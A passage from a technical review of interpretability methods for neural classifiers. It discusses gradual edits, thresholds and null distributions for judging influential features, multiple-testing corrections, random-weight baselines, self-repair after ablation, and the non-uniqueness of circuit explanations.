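Flips and average drops both compare the original picture with a single edited version. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, make the change gradually instead. They give an image editor an instruction such as "change the fur color to black", raise the guidance scale in small steps, and record the classifier's output at each one. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average steepness of the resulting curve:

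score = (1/n) Σ |slope of the output at step i|

A score of 0.01 means that the probability changes by about one percentage point per step.

A curve can show effects that comparing only its two ends would miss. An age classifier might become less confident that a brown-haired person is young as their hair turns grey, then more confident again as it turns white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blond. If the probability of "young" goes from 0.9 to 0.3 and back to 0.9, comparing the two ends gives an effect of zero.

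Penzel and Denzler found an effect of this shape by photographing toy animals on a turntable. CLIP matched each animal to its name best when the animal stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Comparing only the front and back views could have missed most of this effect.

They also trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs, two of them on data in which fur colour predicted the animal. Darkening the fur of one light-coloured dog changed the answer of both biased classifiers but not the unbiased one. Yet the biased classifiers' scores were 0.0109 and 0.0110, barely above the unbiased classifier's 0.0099.

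This may be because the score counts movement in both directions. The settings in Penzel and Denzler (2025), an extended version of the paper, work out to 92 pictures for this edit. With 92 pictures, a score of 0.0099 implies that the probability moved by about 0.9 in total. The unbiased classifier's curve never crosses 0.5, so it can't have risen that far in one direction and probably moved up and down. The curve and the change of label are more informative here than the score.

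To check whether a curve is more than random fluctuation, they shuffle the order of its outputs 10,000 times and compare the scores. This tests whether the output follows the order of the edits but doesn't measure how large the effect is. Darkening the background passed the test even for a classifier with a score of only 0.00006.

The score's reported accuracy at predicting whether an edit will change the classifier's answer is 82% to 84% on the biased classifiers, compared with 57% to 68% for heatmaps. This comparison favours the score because it uses the classifier's outputs on the edited pictures, which already show whether the answer changed.

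The guidance scale is also an imperfect measure of how much a property has changed. The same setting can turn one dog black and leave another pale, so averaging their curves obscures the point where the classifier's answer changes. Some instructions to darken the background altered the animal's fur or replaced the animal. Penzel and Denzler found these failures by looking at the pictures, and darkened the pixels near the edges instead.

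An edit with a known scale avoids part of this problem. In a test on skin-cancer classifiers, researchers blended a colourful patch into photographs of melanomas and increased its opacity from 0 to 1. For ResNet18, the average score was 0.00531 after training on data where such patches appeared only with harmless moles, and 0.00061 after training without patches. The biased classifier eventually classified the melanomas as harmless.

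Gradual editing requires the user to name a property in advance and can take dozens of pictures per test, so it is poorly suited to searching thousands of directions. It would work better as a second stage after DiDAE. Dividing a top-ranked direction's observed range into equal steps would give a curve with a meaningful horizontal axis, and re-encoding each picture would show whether the intended component changed by the intended amount at each step.

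## Setting the threshold for an influential feature

Detect counts a channel as influential when its edit removes 40% of the logit, DiDAE counts edits that change the label, and the medical study of StylEx counted pictures on which the probability moved by more than 0.15. On the same classifier, these rules could return quite different lists. Part of the trouble is that "influential" can mean several things:

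- Is the effect large enough to matter?
- Is it larger than the effect of an ordinary feature perturbed in the same way?
- Does it recur on inputs that played no part in finding it?

The answers to these questions can differ. Suppressing the landing-gear latent in Sharma's aircraft network lowered the logit far more than suppressing a random latent did, but it changed no prediction, so the effect was unusual but small. If deleting any channel of a small network lowers the margin by 2, a drop of 2 is large but not unusual for that network. The largest of several thousand noisy average effects may look both large and unusual on the images used to measure it, then disappear on new images.

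### Four kinds of cut-off

An absolute cut-off is a fixed amount, such as a drop of 1 in the logit. A relative cut-off is a fraction of the starting value. A top-k list keeps the k features with the largest effects, even if those effects are small, and a label-flip rule keeps the features whose perturbation changes the predicted label. Chen and colleagues use all four at different stages of Detect.

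The table applies three of these rules to a yes-or-no classifier with a single logit.

| Starting logit | Drop | Drop above 1 | Drop above 40% | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | 4.5 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | no | yes | yes |

The 40% rule requires a change of 4 on a logit of 10 but only 0.2 on a logit of 0.5, so a feature passes most easily on pictures that were already near the decision boundary. The drop of 0.3 in the third row counts, while the drop of 3 in the first row doesn't. For this classifier, a label flip is the same rule with the fraction set to 100%, so it favours pictures near the boundary even more. Neither rule is a good way to rank features by how much the classifier relies on them.

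Averaging the fractions makes this worse. If a feature lowers the logit by 0.3 on two pictures whose starting logits are 10 and 0.5, the fractions are 3% and 60%, and their mean is 31.5%. Dividing the total drop by the total starting logit gives 5.7%, which is a fairer summary.

An absolute cut-off treats both pictures alike, but how strict it is depends on the scale of the logits. A compromise is to set the cut-off once per classifier, for example at 20% of the median margin on the test pictures. If the median is 8, a feature counts as influential for any picture where perturbing it lowers the margin by at least 1.6. This cancels the effect of temperature on the logits without making the cut-off easier to meet for pictures near the decision boundary.

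A top-k list always has k entries, even for a network that has learned nothing. It also doesn't show whether the next feature was nearly as strong. Top-k is best suited to choosing which features to examine next, which is mostly how Detect uses it.

Repeating an analysis at several cut-offs shows how much the result depends on the cut-off. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) does this for networks that clean up noisy images instead of classifying them. It selects channels by effect size (d), ablates them and measures how far the signal under study falls.

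| Cut-off on d, ignoring its sign | Channels ablated | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 341 | 59.5% |
| 0.3 | 268 | 49.4% |
| 0.5 (published) | 140 | 43.8% |
| 0.8 | 44 | 9.1% |

The signal falls at every cut-off, so the published cut-off did not create the result. But the share of the signal that the influential channels account for drops from 44% to 9% under a stricter definition of influential. The estimates are also rough, and the 95% interval at the published cut-off runs from 23% to 180%.

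### Why "no effect at all" is a poor null hypothesis

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which assumes there is no effect to find. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The obvious null hypothesis here is that perturbing the feature doesn't change the classifier's confidence.

Almost every feature in a neural network has some effect on the output, because few weights are exactly zero. Unless a channel is inactive on every picture, replacing its activations will probably change the logits, if only in the fourth decimal place. A trained classifier is also deterministic, so the same picture gives the same logits every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, and any change beyond those comes from the perturbation.

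The effect of perturbing a channel varies from picture to picture, so a test of "no effect" checks whether the average effect differs from zero. Suppose perturbing a channel lowers the margin by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between pictures. On 100 pictures, the average is half a standard error from zero, which is not significant. On 10,000 pictures, it is five standard errors from zero and p is below one in a million, even though the channel is no more important. With enough pictures, this test will flag nearly every active channel in the network.

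### Comparing a feature with ordinary ones

A more useful null hypothesis is that the feature matters no more than comparable features do. The experimenter perturbs many of those in the same way, and their effects form the null distribution. With B such draws,

p = (1 + number of draws with an effect at least as large) / (B + 1)

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the observed feature as one of the draws, so p cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1).

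The result depends on which features count as comparable.

| Null distribution | Explanation it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random channels from the whole network | Any channel would have had this effect | The chosen channel may sit in a sensitive layer |
| Random channels from the same layer | Any channel at this depth would have had it | Many may be inactive on the picture |
| Random directions in the same layer, with edits of equal size | Any disturbance of this size would have had it | The network may ignore most directions |
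| The same architecture with random weights | The effect doesn't depend on training | Usually easy to beat |

Layer-matching matters because a channel in an early layer may feed every class. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used layer-matched random sets to test attention heads in a language model, Pythia-410M. They selected eight heads using artificial yes-or-no prompts built from repeated symbols, then ablated them while the model did a different task, reading sixteen short reports and judging whether one state had more support than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Because the heads were selected on a different kind of input, this also tests whether the effect recurs.

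Li and colleagues' main experiment on the symbols is weaker in that respect. They used separate batches to select and evaluate heads, but the prompts are fixed for three of the four symbol orders, so both batches contain the same inputs for those orders.

When features are directions, the chosen and random edits should be equal in size. Ablating a direction subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it. If that part has length 10 for the chosen direction and length 1 for a typical random one, ablating the chosen direction changes the layer's activations ten times as much, so a larger effect is expected from size alone. Scaling the random edits up to length 10 removes this explanation, though such a large push along an unused direction may itself be unnatural.

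### TCAV and random concepts

An early test against random features came with TCAV, the method that gave colour a score of 1.0 in Goyal and colleagues' example with the bars. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it for concepts that a user defines with example pictures. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user does the following:

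1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record their activations in one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra picture, compute the directional derivative S = ∇h · v, where h is the zebra logit as a function of the layer's activations.
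4. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

S is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move towards "striped". If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and because this is positive, the picture counts as one vote for stripes. The method perturbs the activations along a learned direction by an infinitely small step.

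A set of random pictures in place of the stripes would also produce a vector with a score. To rule out such meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, the test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras in one layer. Later users often compare the scores with those of vectors trained on two random sets. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) does this with 30 vectors per concept and reports that the random average is often very close to 0.5.

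The t-test is too easy to pass. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 500 runs is 4.5 standard errors above 0.5. More runs shrink the standard error, but they reuse the same pictures of stripes, so they add little evidence about the concept itself. This is the same problem as with "no effect", with 0.5 in place of zero.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured how badly it can fail. They tested pairs that should be unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks, at five layers of GoogLeNet. They also tried two other null distributions, one made of random directions and the other made by shuffling the labels of the concept pictures and retraining the vector each time (a permutation test). They then compared TCAV's score with that of their own method, RCAV, which takes a step of fixed size along the vector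 and measures the change in probability.

| Null distribution | Flagged with RCAV's score | Flagged with TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Pfau and colleagues found that the null scores don't follow a normal distribution and that the t-test underestimates their spread. Shuffled labels make a stricter comparison than random directions, probably because the shuffled vectors are still fitted to real activations and so tend to point towards directions the network uses. After a correction for multiple tests, RCAV with shuffled labels flagged nothing, while TCAV with its t-test still flagged everything.

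The percentages are rough. They appear to come from only 15 tests (three textures at five layers), so 13% is probably two tests. No one knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises a shark. Still, a test that flags every pair can't show which ones are important.

Another weakness of TCAV's score is that it counts only the sign of S. A concept that raises the logit only slightly on every picture scores 1.0. For a nearly neutral concept, S is close to zero, and small changes in v flip its sign on many pictures at once. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that more example pictures make v more stable but may not stabilise the score. They replace each picture's 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, an S of 0.1 counts as 0.54 and an S of 3 as 0.999.

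### Testing 9,088 channels at once

If none of the 9,088 style channels in Detect's generator were influential, testing each one at p < 0.05 would still produce about 454 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%. For 9,088 tests, the cut-off is about 0.0000055. With B draws from the null distribution, p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so B must be at least 9,088/0.05 − 1 = 181,759. At the speed of Detect's finite-difference screening, those draws would take about 47 minutes per picture if all the channels share one null distribution. If each channel needs its own, the total is 1.65 billion runs per picture.

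There are only 9,088 channels, too few for that many random draws. Ranking each channel against all the others would also be a weak test, because 5% of channels are always in the top 5%.

Knauer and Rodner (2026) ran into this limit in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, where they looked for neurons associated with single medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a network for tabular data, without perturbing anything. One of their two p-values is based on a neuron's rank among 2,304 neurons, so it can't be lower than 1/2,304. Their Bonferroni correction multiplies it by 4,608 times the number of diagnoses. One neuron had the best possible rank and still had a corrected p-value of 1.00. Only two of the four neurons they put forward were significant, both on the other measure, which compares a neuron's association with one diagnosis to its associations with the rest.

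The correction reduces statistical power only slightly when there are few tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares ablated directions in sequence models with 500 random directions from the same layer, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. It runs eight main tests and corrects them with the Holm procedure, a slightly more lenient version of Bonferroni. All corrected p-values are at most 0.02, close to the lowest that 500 draws allow after correction.

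#### Controlling the share of false discoveries

An experimenter who wants a list of leads may accept a few false ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. It works as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the j-th one with 0.05 × j/m.
3. Find the last one that is below its cut-off, and accept it and everything ranked above it.

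For example, five channels might have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.6. Their cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Only the first would pass with a Bonferroni correction, and the first four would pass with no correction.

With 9,088 channels, the 100th smallest p-value only has to be below 0.00055, which is a hundred times the Bonferroni cut-off. If at least 100 channels have strong effects, 1,817 draws are enough to find them. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted channels would be false positives.

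This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. Tests of style channels that change overlapping parts of the same pictures are not independent. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version holds under any dependence, but it divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, which is about 9.7 for 9,088 tests. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses this version to look for connections among 80 neurons. With 6,320 possible connections, about 316 would pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level by chance.

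Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, scored 500 random directions in a 20-unit layer of a toy classifier by how much each one's directional derivative varied between data points. They assumed that most directions were uninteresting and estimated the null distribution from the bulk of the 500 scores, so they needed no separate null draws. The directions in the tails mostly matched the true boundaries between the classes. This method would take little extra computation for 9,088 channels, because the experimenter has already measured their effects, but it fails if a large share of the channels matter.

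The measure used probabilities and varied most among points near a decision boundary. A set of pictures with many borderline cases could therefore produce a different list of influential features than a set of easy pictures would, which is a reason to report the starting margins as well.

#### Comparing with the largest effect

Someone who searches 9,088 channels and reports the strongest should compare its effect with the largest effect among 9,088 ordinary channels. If ordinary effects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, one in twenty exceeds 0.16. But the largest of 9,088 independent effects exceeds 0.38 about half the time and 0.44 one time in twenty.

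The experimenter repeats the whole search many times under the null hypothesis, keeps only the largest effect from each round, and uses the 95th percentile of those effects as the cut-off. Like the Bonferroni correction, this limits the chance of any false positives to 5%. The cut-off is lower than Bonferroni's when the channels' effects rise and fall together, because the largest of many similar numbers isn't much larger than the rest.

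It can also take far less computing. If each round uses a network with random weights, Bonferroni needs 181,759 networks, while this method needs only 20 for the strongest channel to reach p < 0.05. A hundred would make the cut-off more stable.

#### Testing groups before single channels

Redundant channels may each fail a test that they would pass together. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) therefore arranges a layer's units in a tree, with strongly correlated units in the same cluster. It tests the whole layer first, then tests smaller clusters only within those that pass. To pass, a cluster of c units in a layer of M units must have p ≤ 0.05 × c/M. In a layer of 512 channels, the threshold is about 0.0016 for a cluster of 16 and 0.0001 for a single channel.

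The paper applies this to a network that predicts the activity of DNA from its sequence. Its test checks whether a cluster carries information about the target that the other units don't, and involves no perturbation. But the error control requires only valid p-values and a tree built from separate data, so an experimenter could instead ablate each cluster and compare the effect with that of ablating random clusters of the same size.

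### Selecting and testing on different data

None of these corrections is reliable if the experimenter chooses the features and tests them on the same pictures. If 9,088 channels all had a true average effect of zero and were measured on 50 pictures, with a standard deviation of 1 between pictures, each channel's average would have a standard error of 0.14, and the largest average would typically be around 0.54. An experimenter who picked that channel and tested it alone on the same 50 pictures would find an effect nearly four standard errors from zero, even though its expected effect on 50 new pictures is zero. Estimates of real effects also shrink on new data, because the channels at the top of a list tend to be ones whose measured effects were inflated by chance.

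Huang split the data this way in a study of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. Huang ablated each head on 100 examples, picked the five whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word, and measured those five again on another 100 examples.

The first finding is that an existing program ablated heads incorrectly. Within each layer, GPT-2 places its heads' outputs side by side and then mixes them with a learned matrix. To zero a head, an experimenter attaches a hook, which is code that intercepts the activations during a run. Huang found that the program attached its hook after the mixing step, where a head-sized slice contains contributions from all the heads in the layer. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the five heads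 selected were entirely different. No statistical test would have caught this error, because the wrong slices can also have real, repeatable effects.

With the hook in the right place, removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on the new examples. A drop of that size cuts a probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets matched by layer. Matching by layer is important because four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers. No random set of either kind had as large an average drop as the chosen set, so p = 0.001 for both comparisons.

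This is good evidence that the effect recurs, but beating random heads is less impressive than it sounds. All 144 heads ranked in nearly the same order on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). When a ranking is that stable, its top five heads will almost always beat five random ones, whatever the heads do.

To test whether the heads matter for copying in particular or for everything the model does, Huang subtracted their effect on simple addition problems from their effect on copying. In GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run planned in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274, so that run did not confirm that the heads matter specifically for copying. The evidence was strong in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, where the difference was 0.492 (p = 0.001).

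The addition task is an awkward control because GPT-2 small got every problem wrong. A given drop in log-probability may mean something different when the model already assigns the answer a very low probability. For an image classifier, the equivalent check is to test the same features on classes they shouldn't affect. The results are easier to interpret if the classifier is about equally accurate on those classes.

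### A network with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found apparent responses in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and proposes testing each finding against networks that can't have learned anything.

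The experimenter makes B copies of the network with random weights and applies the complete method to each one. Each run gives a value of T, the measure of success, such as the size of the strongest effect. The p-value comes from the formula above, with the copies' values of T as the draws. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information out of a network's activations. It does not test perturbations. On film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, a language model. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The individual words already carry much of this information, and random layers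 preserve it.

In a third experiment, probes on the language model Pythia-160M predicted the locations of places from their names. The copies kept the trained word representations and had random weights only in the later layers. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did beat probes on the copies, so the test doesn't reject everything.

The same idea should apply to perturbations. When a generator supplies the edits, the experimenter would keep the generator and randomise only the classifier. An edit that repaints half the picture may change the output of any network, trained or not, and this comparison would reveal that. Logits in an untrained network can have a very different scale from those in a trained one, so the effects need a common unit, such as the standard deviation of each network's margins across pictures.

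*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls passing this test a low bar. A trained network responds to its input in a structured way, so many unremarkable channels may have larger effects than any channel in a random network. The paper suggests stricter alternatives, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained version of the network. Random weights are most useful for catching a broken method, while random channels and directions are better for judging whether one feature stands out from the others.

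### A procedure for setting the threshold

The following steps assume 9,088 candidate channels and a few hundred pictures.

1. Before measuring anything, choose the confidence signal, the perturbation and the smallest effect worth reporting, such as an average drop of 20% of the classifier's median margin.
2. Check the code on one picture. At the point of the edit, only the chosen channel should change, and removing the edit should restore the original logits exactly.
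3. Split the pictures into a selection half and a test half, keeping all edits of the same picture together.
4. On the selection half, perturb every channel and keep the 50 with the largest average drop in margin.
5. On the test half, measure those 50 again in the same direction and with the same step size. Resample the pictures to get a 95% interval for each average.
6. Compare each of the 50 with 999 random directions from its own layer, using edits of equal size. The Bonferroni cut-off for 50 tests is 0.001, which 999 draws can just reach. This takes about 50,000 runs per picture, compared with 1.65 billion for all 9,088 channels.
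7. Call a channel influential if it passes both the minimum effect from step 1 and the comparison in step 6. Report how often it changes the label as a separate number.
8. Count how many channels pass with the minimum effect halved and doubled, and publish all three counts.
9. Repeat the search on at least 20 copies of the classifier with random weights, with effects in units of each copy's spread of margins. If the copies produce about as many influential channels as the trained classifier, look for a fault in the method before interpreting any of them.

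## What a change in confidence shows about cause and meaning

If a channel passes all nine steps, we can say that replacing its map with the map's average lowered the margin by 2.1 on average, in this classifier and on these 500 photographs. This result is causal because nothing else changed at the point of the edit. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that the classifier relies on masts, and each further claim needs its own evidence.

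Even concluding that the classifier lost the information in a channel goes beyond the result. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the image patches in sequence. They replaced one block's output with its average and measured accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then made a change of exactly the same size in the same place, but shuffled its channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed.

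In the smallest model, the shuffled changes lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount as the real ones. Removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the real and shuffled versions differed by only 0.016 points when averaged over the 12 blocks. Most of the drop therefore reflected how fragile the network was at that point. In one layer of DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the two versions differed by 8.7 points, so the test can detect a difference where one exists.

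### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A feature is necessary for the classifier's answer on a given picture if removing the feature changes the answer. It is sufficient if adding it to a picture that lacks it produces the answer. Ablation removes features, so it tests only whether they are necessary.

Suppose a classifier follows one of four simple rules. An experimenter removes the mast feature from a picture with a mast and a sail, then adds it to a picture with neither.

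| The classifier answers "boat" if it detects | Removing the mast | Adding a mast |
|---|---|---|
| a mast | changes the answer | changes the answer |
| a mast or a sail | no change | changes the answer |
| a mast and a sail | changes the answer | no change |
| a sail | no change | no change |

Only the classifier in the last row ignores masts, but ablation gives the same result for the second row because the answer there is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are present and each is enough by itself. The ablation examples included a case of this, in which two channels supplied the same maximum.

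*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination undermines any method that changes one component at a time, because redundancy is very common in neural networks. It distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, where a second cause takes over only when the first is missing. Preemption is easier to uncover, since the experimenter can remove the components already found and see which others begin to matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for transformers by removing a given set of components and looking for others whose ablation then has a larger effect than before. With overdetermination, there may be no single component to start from, so the search may have to cover sets of components.

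Experimenters can add a feature as well as remove one. To test the second row, they can copy the mast channel's map from a boat photograph into the run on a car photograph. This takes one run, the same as an ablation, and detects a dependence that ablation misses.

A group of components can also matter much more than any one of them without being redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed attention heads from models that combine vision and language. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when 21 heads were removed together didn't flip when any one of them was removed alone. The figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3%. The paper describes such cases as compensation, but removing single heads still lowered the original answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7. This looks more like each head contributing part of the effect than like heads acting as spare copies, and an experimenter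 who recorded only label changes couldn't tell the two apart.

### When later layers compensate

A network can also compensate for an ablation, which hides some of the ablation's effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they ablated one attention layer in a language model, a later one often contributed more.

McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named person plays. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the most likely next word, with every other layer's output held fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit drops when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. They ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. One would expect the total effect to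 be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers after it.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because later attention layers made up for part of the drop in the top word's logit, and some late layers that normally lower that logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the drop, so a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would appear to add only about 0.6. The model had never trained with dropout, so training with missing parts can't explain the result.

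Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and ablating a head sometimes raised the logit.

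Possibly 30% of the repair came from the model dividing its final activations by their overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15. Removing it leaves 14.5, and a 2% amplification raises that to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Vision transformers normalise their final activations in a similar way, so single ablations there probably understate direct effects too.

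#### Backup or counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on after an ablation. In their account, some components push against the ablated one all the time, and removing it only releases the pressure. They tested language models that judge statements true or false, and varied the strength λ of the main signal gradually. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at 0 it sits halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite version. The contribution of a later component r then follows a straight line:

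E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what the component contributes by itself, and γ_r is how strongly it responds to the main signal. A component with a negative γ_r is a counterweight. Of the 81 directions tested across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two new strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

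The distinction affects how to interpret a small ablation effect. Suppose a mast channel directly adds 4 to the boat logit. In one network, another component always cancels three-quarters of this contribution. In a second network, a backup component adds 3 once the mast channel is removed. Ablating the mast channel lowers the logit by only 1 in both networks.

| Strength of the mast channel | Net contribution with a counterweight | Net contribution with a backup |
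|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 |
| 0% | 0 | 3 |

Fully ablating the mast channel lowers the logit by 1 in both networks. That drop equals the channel's net contribution in the intact network with a counterweight, but it is much smaller than the channel's contribution in the intact network with a backup. Halving the channel distinguishes the two networks, since the logit falls by 0.5 with the counterweight and by 2 with the backup.

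Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. Their results mainly cover one kind of task, plus a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small where seven of ten heads fit the line. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely, and this evidence is too narrow to overturn that view.

#### Compensation in an image classifier

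Kousar and Zia provide the closest evidence for image classifiers. They removed all the blocks of one type from the smallest MambaVision model, then repeated the test with shuffled changes of the same size. Blocks in the same stage of the network shared one shuffle so that their changes could still add up. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Blocks removed | Sum of the single removals | All removed together | Shuffled changes together |
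|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Six attention blocks | 3.0 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

Across three model sizes, the joint loss was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single losses. Shuffled changes also compound, but much less, so the network loses something specific when a whole group is removed. The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks, because when Kousar and Zia compared the four strongest pairs with shuffled changes, only one compounded significantly more.

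The proposed explanation, compensation, may be right, but these losses are measured in accuracy, and accuracy losses can compound even when the effects on the margin simply add up. The shuffled control removes only part of this problem because shuffled changes, unlike the loss of real evidence, have no reason to push consistently against the correct class. Reporting the same comparison in margins would help.

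### Several explanations for the same results

An experimenter may go beyond listing influential features and propose an explanation of how they work together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests leave only one such explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

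Eighty-five circuits in the network gave the right answers with everything else deleted. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates such as "and" and "or" in about 536 consistent ways. A test in the opposite direction started from two candidate algorithms and swapped activations between inputs to see whether the network responded as each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, at 159 different sets of locations in total.

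Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. The last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits. Near-duplicates probably inflate some of these counts, since adding an idle neuron to a working circuit gives another working circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still leaves more than one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that large classifiers with many classes may have fewer competing explanations than these toy networks.

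The main reply is that these tests are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two neurons, A and B, copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If the only test is to delete everything outside the proposed explanation, then "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all pass. Choosing the smallest explanation leaves a tie between A and B, and because the two are interchangeable, no general preference can break it.

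Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1. This rules out "B alone", which predicts 0. The same test on B rules out "A alone", so only "A and B" remains. When some explanation fits perfectly, as it does here, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit.

The example is easy because the experimenter already knows which test will tell the candidates apart. In a large classifier, two channels may duplicate each other on some pictures but not on others, and no one has a general way to find the right tests. Even swapping activations, a rich kind of intervention, ruled out neither of the two XOR algorithms.

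Perturbing several features together can reveal structure that perturbing them one at a time misses. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered the language model Qwen3-1.7B by adding multiples of sparse-autoencoder directions to its activations. When they suppressed any one of three related directions at a moderate strength, the model could still do ordinary tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 outputs kept the layout of an answer but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in none of 360 outputs with five other sets of three directions, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions that distorted the activations equally. Some of the other sets damaged the text more often in other ways, so the finding concerns the kind of damage rather than the amount.

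Méloux and colleagues also consider whether having several explanations matters. If the aim is to predict or control the classifier, any explanation that does this well may be good enough. That is reasonable for someone who wants to repair a fault and can test the repair. It is less reassuring when the explanations give the same predictions on every test so far but different predictions for new pictures. A ranking of features avoids much of this difficulty because it records only the measured effect of each channel, which is the same whichever account of the mechanism is correct.

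### One channel, several changes

When the feature is a channel in a generator, attributing a change in confidence to one attribute depends on the channel changing only that attribute. The usual evidence for this is Wu and colleagues' disentanglement score, which is 0.75 for StyleSpace and 0.54 for the earlier W space. Detect cites these scores as a reason for editing StyleSpace, but acknowledges that the separation is imperfect.

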